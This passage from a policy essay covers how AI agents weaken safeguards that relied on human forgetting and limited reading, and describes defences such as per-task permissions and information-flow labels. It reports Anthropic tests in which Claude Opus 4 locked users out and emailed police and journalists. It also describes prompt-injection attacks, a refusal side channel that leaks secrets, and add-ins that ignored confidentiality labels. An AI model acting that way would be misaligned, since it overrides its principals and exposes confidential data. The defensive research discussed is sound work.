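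An agent's memory could instead expire automatically. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, ask whether an agent should keep a perfect archive or forget gradually, as a human assistant does. They give the example of a user who tells an agent to forget a peanut allergy, forgets having done so, and months later asks it to order lunch. A fixed expiry date could create the same risk. A human assistant who orders lunch every week remembers the allergy because it keeps coming up, but a simple timer deletes it on the same schedule as gossip.

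### Meetings that now have transcripts

Ordinary conversation seldom left a record, so nobody had to decide when to delete one. Minutes of meetings list decisions, and attendees usually remember the gist of what others said but few of their exact words. People could suggest a bad idea or complain about a client without expecting to hear their words again. AI notetakers have removed that protection wherever someone switches one on, because they record, transcribe and summarise meetings.

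Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes two American cases. In one, Lindsay Waninger, an environmental scientist, lost her job at a New Jersey engineering company in a video meeting on 3 February 2025. After she left the call, the managers stayed on and the AI notetaker, Fireflies.ai, kept transcribing. It later emailed her a link to a transcript of the whole conversation, in which one manager hoped that her replacement would be "a relatively strapping young man". She sued for sex discrimination in August 2026. The Employer Handbook's *That Time an AI Note-Taker Turned a Termination Call* (2026) stresses that this is her account and that no court has decided whether it is true.

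If it is, the managers were relying on the privacy people ordinarily have from someone who has left the room. Parker Poe's *Your AI Notetaker Is Still Listening* (2026) observes that the notetaker did what the company had configured it to do. It also makes the more important point that there would have been no lawsuit if nobody had made the remark.

The other case is a proposed class action against Otter.ai, whose notetaker joins online meetings. The plaintiffs say it recorded them without everyone's consent and that the company used the recordings to train its models. Otter replied that it was only providing a service to the person who invited it. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), the court decided only that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper, so they could continue. Clifford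 Chance goes further and writes that the court found Otter to be one. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed the plaintiffs' computer-hacking claims.

People in a meeting can at least see Otter's notetaker on the list of participants. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a lawsuit against Granola, which captures the sound from one user's computer and allegedly advertises that others won't know it is there. Granola can notify the other participants, but only if the user turns that feature on. In a third case, a judge dismissed a complaint about Google's AI features in email and meetings because the plaintiffs could not identify any personal information that the AI had accessed. That requirement is difficult to meet for people who cannot see what an agent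 has read. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint.

These laws deal mainly with consent. Using a notetaker is lawful when everyone in the meeting agrees to it, but it still produces a transcript, and the people who agreed may not think about how that transcript will read in three years.

### Legal privilege and evidence

In the US, attorney-client privilege keeps confidential conversations between lawyers and clients out of court, but a client can lose the privilege by sharing those conversations with an outsider. The company that provides an AI notetaker may count as an outsider. Courts have not squarely decided the question, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cahill Discusses A.I. Note Takers in Corporate Meetings* (2026).

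The closest rulings concern people who typed into chatbots. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) ruled that privilege did not cover about 31 documents that a fraud defendant had made with Claude while preparing his defence. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on his conversations and disclose them to others. His lawyers had also not told him to use Claude; if they had, Rakoff wrote, it might arguably have counted as their agent. Judges in Michigan and Colorado have protected AI material made by people who represented themselves, under a separate rule for work done to prepare for a lawsuit. The case for confidentiality would probably be stronger for a business notetaker whose provider promises not to train on transcripts than it was for Heppner's account.

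Lawyers are reacting cautiously to AI recording. The New York City Bar Association requires them to get a client's consent before an AI system records a call, and urges them to consider whether recording is wise. Its later guidance on calls with nonclients allows recording where the lawyer has permission, but warns that it may still be unwise, according to Law360's *NYCBA Cautions Against Recording Nonclient Calls*. PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026) reports that some corporate lawyers now remove AI notetakers before a meeting starts.

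A Delaware case shows what they are worried about. The hedge fund ATG wanted to replace the board of Empery Digital, and the board rejected its candidates. According to Sidley's *When the Meeting Minutes and the AI Transcript Don’t Match* (2026), the official minutes said the board had adopted one defensive measure to protect stockholders, but in the AI transcript the chairman called it "necessary in order for the board to remain in its position". In August 2026, the court ruled for ATG because the directors had breached their duties by rejecting a valid nomination, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates Board’s Rejection of Activist Nomination Notice* (2026). The transcripts did not decide the case, but the judge cited them when assessing the board's motives. Nothing in the opinion suggests that anyone disputed their accuracy.

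Sidley warns that a record of every remark could discourage frank debate, because a director who argues against a plan to test it may be quoted years later as if the objection were sincere. The concern is reasonable, though Sidley does not measure the effect. Transcripts also keep remarks that the speaker took back a minute later. Errors in a transcript become harder to correct as the participants forget what they said, which leaves the faulty transcript as the best evidence.

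### The case for exact records

Forgetting often benefits people who said something they should not have. Without the transcript, Waninger would have had only the explanation that things were not "working out". ATG's investors would have had only the minutes, which the board's own side wrote and approved. Law firms that advise employers and boards have an interest in treating such records as a danger, but the records may be an employee's or stockholder's only proof.

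Human memory is also a poor substitute for a record in court. *Remembering conversation in group settings* describes a murder trial in which a witness testified to overhearing Joey Watkins boast about the shooting to other people in a car park. The witness recounted in some detail what Watkins supposedly said, but people often misremember conversations, especially ones they took no part in. A recording would have settled whether he said it. Courts may also misjudge honest witnesses. *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews* describes a common belief that memories only fade, which leads people to distrust a detail that a witness first mentions in a later interview. An exact record of the event would be a better test of that detail than when the witness first mentioned it.

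The best compromise is probably to decide before a meeting whether it needs a transcript. An employer might record disciplinary hearings, where the weaker party may need proof, and leave early discussions of a plan unrecorded. Clifford Chance recommends restricting notetakers in sensitive meetings and turning off automatic sharing, which would have kept the managers' conversation out of Waninger's inbox. These measures protect a company from embarrassment but also make discrimination harder to discover. Banning approved notetakers won't bring back unrecorded conversations, because staff can buy recorders built into tie clips, credit cards and glasses.

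People can use exact records to hold others accountable only if they have access to them. The American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a judge in Washington state ruled that patients have no right to the audio that AI systems record in the examination room. The judge compared the audio to a doctor's handwritten notes. If a patient and a clinic later disagreed about what the doctor said about a drug's risks, a clinic that still had the recording could check the exact words, while the patient would have to rely on memory.

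## Procedures and laws sized to limited reading and noticing

Legislators often grant rights that the responsible office could not honour if everyone used them. Anyone may ask a British public body for its records, for example, but writing the request is tedious and arguing with a refusal is worse, so most people never do either, and this limits the office's workload. Other laws are tolerable because most small breaches go unseen. A driver who does 33 miles an hour in a 30 zone usually gets no ticket, and the limit would be far less popular if every such trip produced one. AI agents weaken both of these latent constraints, because they can write requests and appeals with almost no effort and read records that nobody used to check.

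### Terms that nobody reads

Companies also depend on limited reading when they write terms of service. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. About 74% clicked "quick join" and skipped the privacy policy. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch calculated that, at an ordinary reading speed, the privacy policy would take 30 minutes and the terms of service 16. Readers spent an average of 73 seconds on the privacy policy and 51 seconds on the terms of service.

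Sovern quotes one of the terms, which required users to give the company their first-born child. According to IBTimes UK, 98% of the participants missed it. Students joining a free website have little at stake, so they may skim more than someone taking out a mortgage would. No court would enforce that clause, but people also fail to object to ordinary terms on automatic renewal or refunds because they don't notice them.

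An agent can warn its user about unfair terms, but the user may then lose a legal argument. People who challenge an unfair term often say they had no real chance to notice it. A company could reply that the customer's own agent read every word. If the agent's summary left the term out, a court would have to decide whether the customer knew about it anyway.

### Requests and complaints that take seconds to write

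Freedom of information (FOI) laws, which let people ask for official records, provide some of the best evidence of what happens when writing becomes easy. UK government departments and agencies received 94,526 requests in 2025, according to Civil Service World's *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*. That was 14% more than in 2024 and the most since monitoring began in 2005.

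Complaints about refusals and delays grew much faster. They go to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), whose director for FOI, Warren Seddon, gave evidence to a UK Parliament committee in May 2026. Complaints had risen 40% in a year, from 7,639 to 10,713, after two decades of growing 20–25% every five years. The two increases are not strictly comparable, because the complaints also concern councils, schools and hospitals. But the difference would be explained by Seddon's account, in which people who received a refusal used to see that the next step was an "internal review" and give up, whereas they can now ask an AI tool what to do and get a couple of legalistic-looking pages. If he is right, much of the deterrent effect of the effort involved came after the initial request.

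This failure shows up as a backlog, unlike the silent failures in earlier sections. The ICO's open cases rose from just under 1,500 to nearly 4,000. Once staff are fully occupied, every extra case joins the queue, so a 40% rise in complaints more than doubled it. The ICO aims to assign an ordinary complaint to a case officer within 12 weeks. *Freedom of Information in the news* (Miller, 2026) reports that this was taking eight months and that the ICO expected it to take 16 months by the end of the financial year.

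Seddon thinks AI is probably the cause but told the committee he had no evidence to prove it. In an ICO poll, about 12% of people said they had made a request because an AI tool suggested it. Ben Worthy, an academic who surveys council FOI officers, told the same committee that the officers thought 5% of requests were AI-assisted in January 2025 and 11% a year later. These figures are the officers' impressions, and "assisted" could mean anything from correcting the spelling to writing the entire request.

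Software can look for AI text more systematically. foimonkey trained a classifier on requests made through the website WhatDoTheyKnow and found a steep rise in AI-style writing from early 2023. The classifier correctly labelled 99.9% of more than 770,000 requests from before ChatGPT as human, so false alarms can't explain the rise, but this doesn't show how many AI-written requests it misses. A researcher concluded that at least 29% of the requests the US Department of Education received in July contained AI-written text, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

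Some of the American growth comes from companies that collect records from thousands of agencies and use AI to turn them into sales leads for businesses that want government customers. SmartProcure and Pursuit each send roughly 180,000 requests a year, and NationGraph claims to send 10,000 a day. Some reach places like Panton, Vermont, a town of 660 people whose clerk also handled its budgets and tax disputes. The clerk told MIT Technology Review that answering the requests felt like doing unpaid research at the taxpayers' expense.

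*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) describes 84 cases, found in a search of 12 countries, in which officials or another reputable source blamed AI for a surge in the number or complexity of submissions. In 87% of the cases, people used AI to write legally sophisticated text and handled the rest of the process themselves. German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025, and some of the letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages. Because the paper includes only cases already attributed to AI, it can't show how common such surges are or how much AI contributed to them.

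Some increases in complaints have explanations other than AI. Berry's *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (2026) reports that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received 6.6 million complaints last year, more than twice as many as in 2024, and blamed credit repair firms and social media influencers. *News from the Ombudsman* (2026), from England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, reports a 33% rise and attributes it to a widening gap between what people expect from public services and what they get. An office that blames AI for a surge may not consider whether the service has become worse.

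Schmitz and colleagues point out that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. If agents helped everyone entitled to a benefit to claim it, spending could exceed the budget even if the department had followed every rule and received no improper claims.

### The case for easier complaints

Effort is a poor way to decide who deserves an answer, because it favours people with spare time, good education and fluent English, none of which makes a complaint more justified. The ICO upholds about 55% of complaints at least in part. If the people who used to give up had cases about as good as those who persisted, more than half of them were entitled to something they never got. People who complain now but would once have given up might have weaker cases, and the proportion upheld over the next two years should help show whether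 they do.

In *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum collected monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies and found a broad upward trend. He calls the evidence for AI's role circumstantial, but thinks AI may be helping ordinary people assert their rights. An American study he cites found signs of AI-generated text in 18% of complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and experience there suggests the tools may particularly help people with less proficient English.

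Officials can also make a process tedious on purpose. In *When AI meets weaponized incompetence*, Beckett (2026) describes months of trying to get documents on nicotine policy from the European Commission. He runs a website on the subject and is not a neutral judge of the Commission. By his account, the Commission often ignores requests or finds excuses to refuse them, and an appeal takes another month and frequently ends in a complaint to the European Ombudsman. Beckett is building an agent to file the requests, and a public body that relies on people giving up has little standing to complain if they use such tools to persist.

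The gain is smaller when AI sends people to the wrong office. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, received 2,725 complaints in 2025, up from 555, and linked the increase to AI tools. Only 133 were admissible, 23% more than the year before, according to Agence Europe. The office could therefore take up only about 25 of the roughly 2,170 extra complaints. The European Ombudsman had a milder version of the same problem. Its complaints rose by 54%, while the inquiries it opened rose by 19%. It believes complaints rose partly because AI tools recommend the office.

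Staff still have to read misdirected complaints, which leaves them less time for valid ones. Someone with a strong case now waits months longer at the ICO than before the surge. Easier access improves justice only if the office can also decide more cases or quickly turn away hopeless ones.

### How many offences are in one drive

Police officers see only a tiny fraction of speeding and let some of that go. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues, tested what happens when software detects all of it. Hartzog and a co-author presented the paper at a 2013 conference (Robohub, *We Robot Conference*, 2013). Speed limits looked easy to enforce automatically because a driver who breaks one is guilty whatever the reason (Practical Ethics, *Strict-ish liability?*). The researchers recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and gave the data to 52 programmers,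 who each wrote a program to enforce the limits.

All the programmers had the same speed data and speed limits, but their programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the choice behind much of this variation, which was whether to count each reading as a separate offence or a run of consecutive readings as one. An officer with a speed gun rarely faced this choice because she could not track a car's speed continuously.

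A hypothetical drive shows the effect of such choices. Suppose a sensor reads the car's speed once a second, and the car is over the limit for 20 minutes in total, across 12 separate stretches. In three of those stretches, it is more than 10% over.

| How the program counts | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading over the limit | 1,200 |
| Each continuous stretch over the limit | 12 |
| Each stretch more than 10% over | 3 |
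| The whole drive as one offence | 1 |

The programmers had no legal training and worked alone, whereas a real authority would give them a single specification. Whoever wrote that specification would decide how harsh the law is, a decision legislators had left to thousands of officers without ever discussing it. Stanford CIS's *If you hate red-light cameras, you'll really hate speeding ticket robots* quotes Hartzog as saying that turning even a simple law into code is "significantly more complicated than one thought".

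Penalties also reflect how rarely offenders are caught. If police notice one speeding offence in 100 and the fine is $150, drivers pay an average of $1.50 per offence. A system that detects every offence would make the same law 100 times as severe unless legislators cut the fine to $1.50. The smaller fine might be fairer, since everyone who speeds would pay it, not just the few who happen to be caught. But it would look absurd to voters, so a legislature might well leave the old fine in place.

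### What an organisation knows once its agent has read everything

Staff break company rules much as drivers break speed limits. They round up their hours, spend $4 too much on dinner and occasionally skip a safety check, and managers hear about very little of it. Suppose a company asks an agent to look for duplicate payments in a year of invoices, expense claims and messages. Along the way, the agent logs 3,000 small breaches of company rules and one message in which a technician mentions that a machine ran all afternoon without its guard, but no manager opens the log.

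It is unclear whether the company now knows about the machine. The law generally treats an employer as knowing what its employees learn on the job, but an AI agent isn't an employee or any other legal person. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over trades made by software, Singapore's highest court considered what the programmer knew rather than attributing knowledge to the program. But that software followed fixed rules and the programmer could predict its behaviour, whereas nobody who configured the company's agent knew it would read about a machine guard.

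The answer also depends on the duty. American online services must report images of child sexual abuse that they actually know about, but have no general duty to search for them. Under such a law, a company could argue that it did not actually know what was in a log nobody had opened. US workplace safety law is stricter, because it also covers hazards that an employer could have discovered with reasonable diligence. After an accident, an employer would struggle to explain why it could not have discovered a hazard recorded in its own log.

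These rules discourage companies from asking their agents to look for breaches. A company that never asks has less to explain later, though US courts can treat people as knowing something if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. Lawyers may therefore advise a company to restrict what its agent reports, which would leave hazards such as an unguarded machine uncorrected. A better policy would require the agent to report serious hazards to a named person and leave trivial breaches unrecorded.

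Keeping records of trivial breaches is dangerous for employees. If everyone has broken some rule, a manager who wants to dismiss a troublesome employee can ask the agent for that employee's breaches and get a list of 14. The average employee might have 15, but nobody asks about the other employees. Each breach on the list is genuine, so the dismissal looks like ordinary discipline. Such a case used to take a lot of work to assemble because people noticed fewer breaches.

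An agent may also act on what it finds without waiting for a manager. Anthropic's 2025 system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which the model found apparent serious wrongdoing by its users. When it had command-line access and was told to act boldly, it often locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and the police. In one test, it reported apparently falsified clinical trial data to US regulators. The scenarios were artificial and gave the model unusually broad permissions, and Anthropic advised caution with instructions that encourage such behaviour.

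In its 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorisation, at least for now, because its judgement isn't good enough and mistakes could do great harm. This caution is sensible given how much an agent can read. Each month, an agent that reads 200,000 messages and misjudges one in 10,000 would make 20 false accusations. A human whistle-blower is usually discouraged from careless reports by knowing the people involved and risking a career by speaking. But an agent that never reports anything outside the company leaves the decision with managers, who may be committing the fraud themselves.

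### Who bears the cost of the replacements

Governments can replace the lost effort with explicit controls. They had already responded to AI in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. In 21 of the 84 cases they introduced AI tools of their own, and in 14 they made submitting harder.

| Control | What it limits | Who bears most of the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | Number of submissions | People with little money |
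| Quota | Number from one sender | Journalists, and advisers who file for many clients |
| Identity check | Bots and false names | People without digital ID, or with reason to fear the office |
| Automated sorting | Staff time per case | People whose cases are unusual or badly explained |
| Written tolerance | Punishment of small breaches | People whom the rule protects |

Fees are quick to introduce, and Australia has considered bringing them back for FOI requests, but they work less well against companies than one might expect. At $5 a request, Pursuit would pay about $900,000 a year for its 180,000 requests, under 4% of the $25.5 million it has raised from investors. The same $5 might stop someone on benefits from questioning a decision. Charging for a benefit application is also illegal in many places.

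A free allowance with a fee for everything beyond it would be fairer, since most people complain rarely. But the office would need to know who is asking, or a bulk sender could use more names. Schmitz and colleagues favour digital identity for the most exposed services, partly because it also lets an office fill in forms for people. Digital identity would be a worse fit for FOI in the UK, where authorities are supposed to judge a request without regard to who made it. Quotas and fees also don't limit length, because a 4,000-page letter counts as one submission.

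Ireland's data protection regulator advises people to "submit something short and to the point", according to Brennan (2026), in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*. A word limit on the first submission would be firmer than advice. It would be little trouble for honest complainants, especially now that AI can shorten a letter as easily as lengthen it, and staff could ask for more when a case needs it.

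British authorities can already refuse a request that is vexatious or would cost more than £600 to answer, or £450 outside central government. ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) confirms that a request is not invalid just because AI wrote it. Authorities may still refuse requests that are repetitive, excessively burdensome or intended only to disrupt their work. These tests are better than a general fee because they concern the burden of a particular request. But an official still has to read the request first, and an authority that dislikes scrutiny may call a persistent critic vexatious. The ICO is meant to catch such abuse, but its queue now makes that slow. Authorities can't simply stop answering. Miller reports that the ICO recently took action against a council over its backlog and that another public body was reprimanded for "suspending" one person's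 right to ask.

Automated sorting adds capacity without discouraging anyone. It could direct misaddressed complaints to the right office within seconds, which would have helped with most of the complaints sent to the European Data Protection Supervisor. Letting software decide which complaints have merit is riskier. An applicant who writes poorly could lose to one whose agent has learned what the software favors, and a submission might contain hidden text meant to manipulate the software. The software should therefore be allowed to redirect or group cases, but a person should approve any rejection.

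Alex Parsons of mySociety, the charity that runs WhatDoTheyKnow, asked the parliamentary committee whether something once rationed by difficulty should now be rationed "in a different way" or whether the wider system could become more efficient. WhatDoTheyKnow publishes the answers to requests, so one reply can serve everyone who has the same question. An agent that finds the answer online has no reason to suggest a new request. Publishing answers is the option that burdens requesters least, but officials must check the records for personal details more carefully because agents can combine whatever officials publish.

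Enforcement needs a different kind of limit, because the problem there is too much punishment. A written tolerance states which breaches a system will ignore, such as speeds up to 10% over the limit or meals up to $5 over the allowance. It makes the official's old discretion public and applies it equally to everyone. But drivers who know the margin will treat it as the new limit, and pedestrians will face faster cars. Police could lower the posted limit to compensate, but then nobody would be meant to take the sign literally. An officer could also excuse someone rushing to a hospital, but a fixed percentage allows no such exception, so an automated system would still need a person to hear appeals, which would be easy to write.

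## Controls on access, volume and flow

An organisation can replace lost effort with fees, quotas or written tolerances only after someone notices that the effort was the safeguard. It can look for such hidden dependencies before they cause harm by imagining, for each safeguard, a worker that reads everything it is allowed to open, remembers all of it, connects every piece and never tires. If harm would follow even though nobody broke a rule, the safeguard depends on a human limit.

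### Testing a safeguard

A law firm might use one shared agent to serve two rival supermarket chains, Alder and Birch. A note in Alder's file gives $40 a square foot as the most Alder would pay for a site on Mill Road. When Birch's lawyer asks what to offer for the site, the agent has already read the note and suggests $41. The firm's rules allow this, so Alder was relying on the inattention of Birch's lawyers to keep its limit private.

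The firm can then restore the limits one at a time to see which would have prevented the harm. Forgetting alone would not have been enough, because the agent could have searched the files again. Limited reading would have kept the agent to Birch's files, where it would never have found the figure, so the firm should start by controlling access. Removing the limits one at a time would be misleading, because their effects multiply and the remaining three could still make harm look unlikely.

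An encrypted disk passes the test because even a tireless reader can't read it without the key. An alarm set to go off at 500 downloads a day fails, since a patient thief can stay below that number. Many safeguards will fail, so an organisation has to rank them by the harm their failure would allow. The test also covers only harms that someone has thought of.

### Permission for a task

Per-task permission gives an agent only the files and tools it needs for one job and revokes them when the job ends, so the agent no longer inherits all of its user's access. An agent drafting Birch's offer would get Birch's folder, public property records and a word processor. It could not open Alder's folder, even though Birch's lawyer could.

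*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that gives some idea of the benefit. The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office tasks, such as making payments and reservations, in which attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. One defence was to have the model discard every tool the task did not need before it started work. This cut successful attacks from 152 to 20. The defence restricted tools rather than files, and it could not stop an attack that used a tool the task needed.

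Per-task permission works less well when the task is vague. A question about what supermarkets are paying for space seems to require every supermarket's file. A lawyer may also tick "all retail clients" because that is quicker than choosing folders, which restores the agent's old access. The firm can make the narrow choice the default and ask for a reason when someone widens it, but people soon learn which reasons will be accepted.

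Microsoft recommends that outside AI tools fetch as little as possible by default, such as a file's details instead of its contents, and require the user to ask for more. Even the details can reveal a lot, as with a file named "Alder: Mill Road bid". In Microsoft's tests of competing products, Claude told a user outside a site's permitted groups that it had found a file there, and gave a rough summary based on search data.

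### Checking the audience before the model reads

Closing Alder's folder does not remove what the agent remembers from earlier work. *Authorization Before Context* proposes storing each fact with a list of the people who were present when the agent recorded it. The software puts the fact into the model's context only if everyone who will see the answer is on that list. When the software can't tell who is present, it uses only public facts.

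Under this rule, a note from a meeting with Alder's lawyers never enters the model's context when Birch's lawyer asks a question, so the model can't quote the note, hint at it or let it influence the advice. A filter on the finished answer would reliably catch only direct quotes.

In 79 invented scenarios, no forbidden fact entered the context. The software fell back on public facts in all 16 scenarios that required it. The absence of forbidden facts was almost guaranteed by the design, because the software only compares lists. It shows that the software applied the rule in these scenarios, but not that a real firm's lists would be correct.

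The rule also withholds some harmless information. If Alder's lawyer and Birch's lawyer separately told the agent that Mill Road floods, it couldn't mention the flooding when the two lawyers met, because neither list contains both names. Summaries that mix facts from several audiences are a bigger problem. The software can't check them fact by fact, so it withholds them from everyone except the agent's owner.

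The rule has a more serious gap when a partner works for both chains. She attended both sets of meetings, so she is on both lists. If she asks the agent to draft Birch's offer, the rule lets it use Alder's maximum, because access depends on who will read the answer and not on which client the work is for. The firm could fix this by treating the client as one of the viewers, so that work for Birch could draw only on facts Birch may know.

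### A separate agent for each client

A simpler fix is to give each client a separate instance of the agent, with its own memory, files and logins. Birch's instance never holds Alder's maximum, no matter who uses it. If every client gets an instance automatically, the firm doesn't have to work out in advance which clients are rivals.

The instances can't share what they learn, so they may do the same research twice. The firm also needs one system that covers all its clients, because it has to check for conflicts before taking on new work. That system should hold names and subjects, not the contents of files.

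Information can still pass between the instances through shared services. If both can query the firm's calendar and billing systems, Birch's instance may find a surveyor's invoice for Alder's visit to Mill Road. The partner can also paste text from one instance into the other.

### Limits on the total as well as the speed

Suppose the firm decides that complete separation wastes too much knowledge, and lets Birch's instance ask Alder's about ordinary market conditions. If Alder has 200 leases, a limit of 20 answers a day would still let Birch's instance learn the terms of all of them in ten days. A limit of 20 leases in total would leave 180 unknown, however long it kept asking.

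The limit has to count facts rather than questions, because one question could return all 200 leases. It should also apply to Birch's team as a whole, because ten lawyers with 20 leases each could pool them. And it should cover only what leaves Alder's instance, so that the instance can still read all of Alder's leases to check them for errors.

Such limits suit large collections, like price databases and banks of exam questions, where a small sample does little damage, but they protect a single number poorly. Suppose Alder's maximum is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 64. Asking whether it is above 32 halves the possibilities, and five more questions that each halve the remaining possibilities identify it exactly. The total of six questions is far below a limit of 20.

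Refusals can leak information in the same way. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes this weakness in CaMeL, a system for securing agents that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. CaMeL blocks forbidden actions, but an attacker who can tell whether an attempt was blocked can learn one yes-or-no fact about a secret. The software around CaMeL retries failed attempts without tracking what they reveal, so the attacker could recover the whole secret one answer at a time. A limit on totals would therefore have to count refusals too, and for Alder's maximum rent the only safe limit is zero.

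### Labels that travel with the information

Information-flow labels attach a restriction to the information itself, so the restriction follows a fact into a summary, a spreadsheet or an email. An output takes the strictest label of its inputs, and the software blocks the output if a recipient lacks clearance for that label.

In the version that Costa and colleagues use, a label lists the people who may read something. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read a memo based on both. At the law firm, the labels might look like this:

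| Material | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| Alder's maximum rent | Alder's lawyers and the managing partner |
| Birch's budget | Birch's lawyers and the managing partner |
| Published report on Mill Road | Everyone |
| Draft offer based on Birch's budget and the report | Birch's lawyers and the managing partner |
| Memo comparing the two clients' limits | The managing partner only |

If the agent used Alder's maximum in an email to Birch's lawyer, the software would block the email, even if the figure had first passed through three summaries. But it would also block Birch's offer to the landlord, who is not on the list for Birch's budget, so a law firm couldn't work without some way to release information.

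Many systems solve this with a second label that tracks trust. The landlord's emails are labeled untrusted because they may contain hidden instructions, and anything they influence becomes untrusted too. The software can then release confidential information if the user asked for it and no untrusted text influenced the decision. This allows Birch's lawyer to have the agent send the offer, while preventing instructions hidden in the landlord's email from making the agent send it.

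This exception is meant to stop outsiders from hijacking the agent, and it treats the user's own requests as legitimate. It would let Birch's lawyer get Alder's maximum just by asking for it. When its clients are rivals, the firm has to turn the exception off and apply the list of readers strictly.

Labels also tend to spread, because everything an agent writes after reading one restricted file inherits the restriction. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that CaMeL avoids this by using two models. A planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program for the whole job, without seeing any of the data. A second model reads the emails and documents but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the rules before every action.

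Costa and colleagues' FIDES system also hides restricted data from its planning model. But the planner can open the data when it has to, and everything it does afterwards carries the stricter label.

### Security gained and tasks lost

With its checks on, FIDES stopped all the AgentDojo attacks. Depending on the kind of work, FIDES completed between 41% and 59% of the ordinary tasks using GPT-4o, while an unprotected agent using the same model completed between 70% and 99%. FIDES did better with a stronger model.

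*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, re-ran CaMeL on the same benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw completed 59, with slightly less complete protection. Published results for CaMeL depend heavily on whether its data rules are switched on. According to Garby and colleagues, switching them on halves the number of banking tasks CaMeL completes. Peters-Gill and colleagues left them off.

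Later systems apply labels in more places. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) keeps them on results that an agent stores between requests. If the agent reads an invoice with a fraudster's account number on Monday, the number is still labelled untrusted when the user asks the agent to pay on Tuesday. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) stores labels with the files on a computer, so they survive when an agent runs commands or starts a new session.

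*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, which labels private records by owner and checks every outgoing message with software that the agent can't bypass. Earlier defences relied on the model to recognise requests for private information. When someone disguised such a request as ordinary teamwork, FlowSeal cut the leak rate from 52.2% to 0.5%.

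| System | Attacks or leaks that succeeded with labels | Ordinary tasks completed without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | 0 | 70–99% | 41–59% |
| SPA, separate requests | 0.0% | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| SPA, linked requests | 0.2% | 62.5% | 35.3% |
| FlowSeal | 0–3.3% of private items | 75.9% (best rival defence) | 72.4% |
| Flowsh, without human approval | 0 of 40 | 94.1% | 58.8% |

The rows come from different tests and models, so they can't be used to rank the systems. FlowSeal probably loses so little because it only protects private records from people who ask for them. Other defences have to handle hidden instructions.

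The Flowsh figures are the most current, since the agent ran on GPT-6.2 Sol. The attack test was severe, because the researchers let the attacker dictate everything the model did after a hostile instruction reached it. The lost tasks were mostly those that combined untrusted and confidential data. The agent completed only 6 of those 27 runs, compared with all 18 that used only trusted data. Much of a law firm's work combines untrusted and confidential data. For example, answering a landlord's email about Mill Road requires both the email and the client's private limit.

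### Asking a person to approve

When a person could approve the blocked actions, Flowsh completed 21 of those 27 runs and 88.2% of all runs. It asked for approval 1.2 times per completed task, versus 6.7 times for an agent that had to ask about every action it couldn't guarantee was safe. Each approval covers a single command, so a mistaken one doesn't allow later leaks.

Kim and colleagues assumed an approver who never makes mistakes. They note, however, that Anthropic found users of its coding tool approve about 93% of permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, so the declining attention is more worrying than the approval rate. It weakens the control that replaced the protection human inattention once gave Alder's file.

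Asking people for approval less often should help. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Prudentia that can plan around actions the rules would block. With one model, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, and it completed almost as many tasks.

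Prudentia also lets a user vouch for an email once instead of approving ten actions based on it. Kolluri and colleagues left out a similar shortcut for releasing private information, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. At the law firm, a lawyer could likewise vouch once for the landlord's email, but someone should approve each release of a client's information, and nobody on Birch's team should be able to approve the release of Alder's information.

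### Where labels fail

The simplest failure is a wrong label. If one of Alder's lawyers saves the Mill Road note in a folder of market research that everyone is allowed to read, the software will pass it to Birch. Flowsh can reduce this risk by treating files without a label as untrusted and private to the user, but it can't detect a wrong label.

Software can also ignore a correct label, as Copilot did with confidential emails. In Microsoft's tests, the ChatGPT and Claude add-ins for Excel summarised open files whose labels prohibited extracting their contents.

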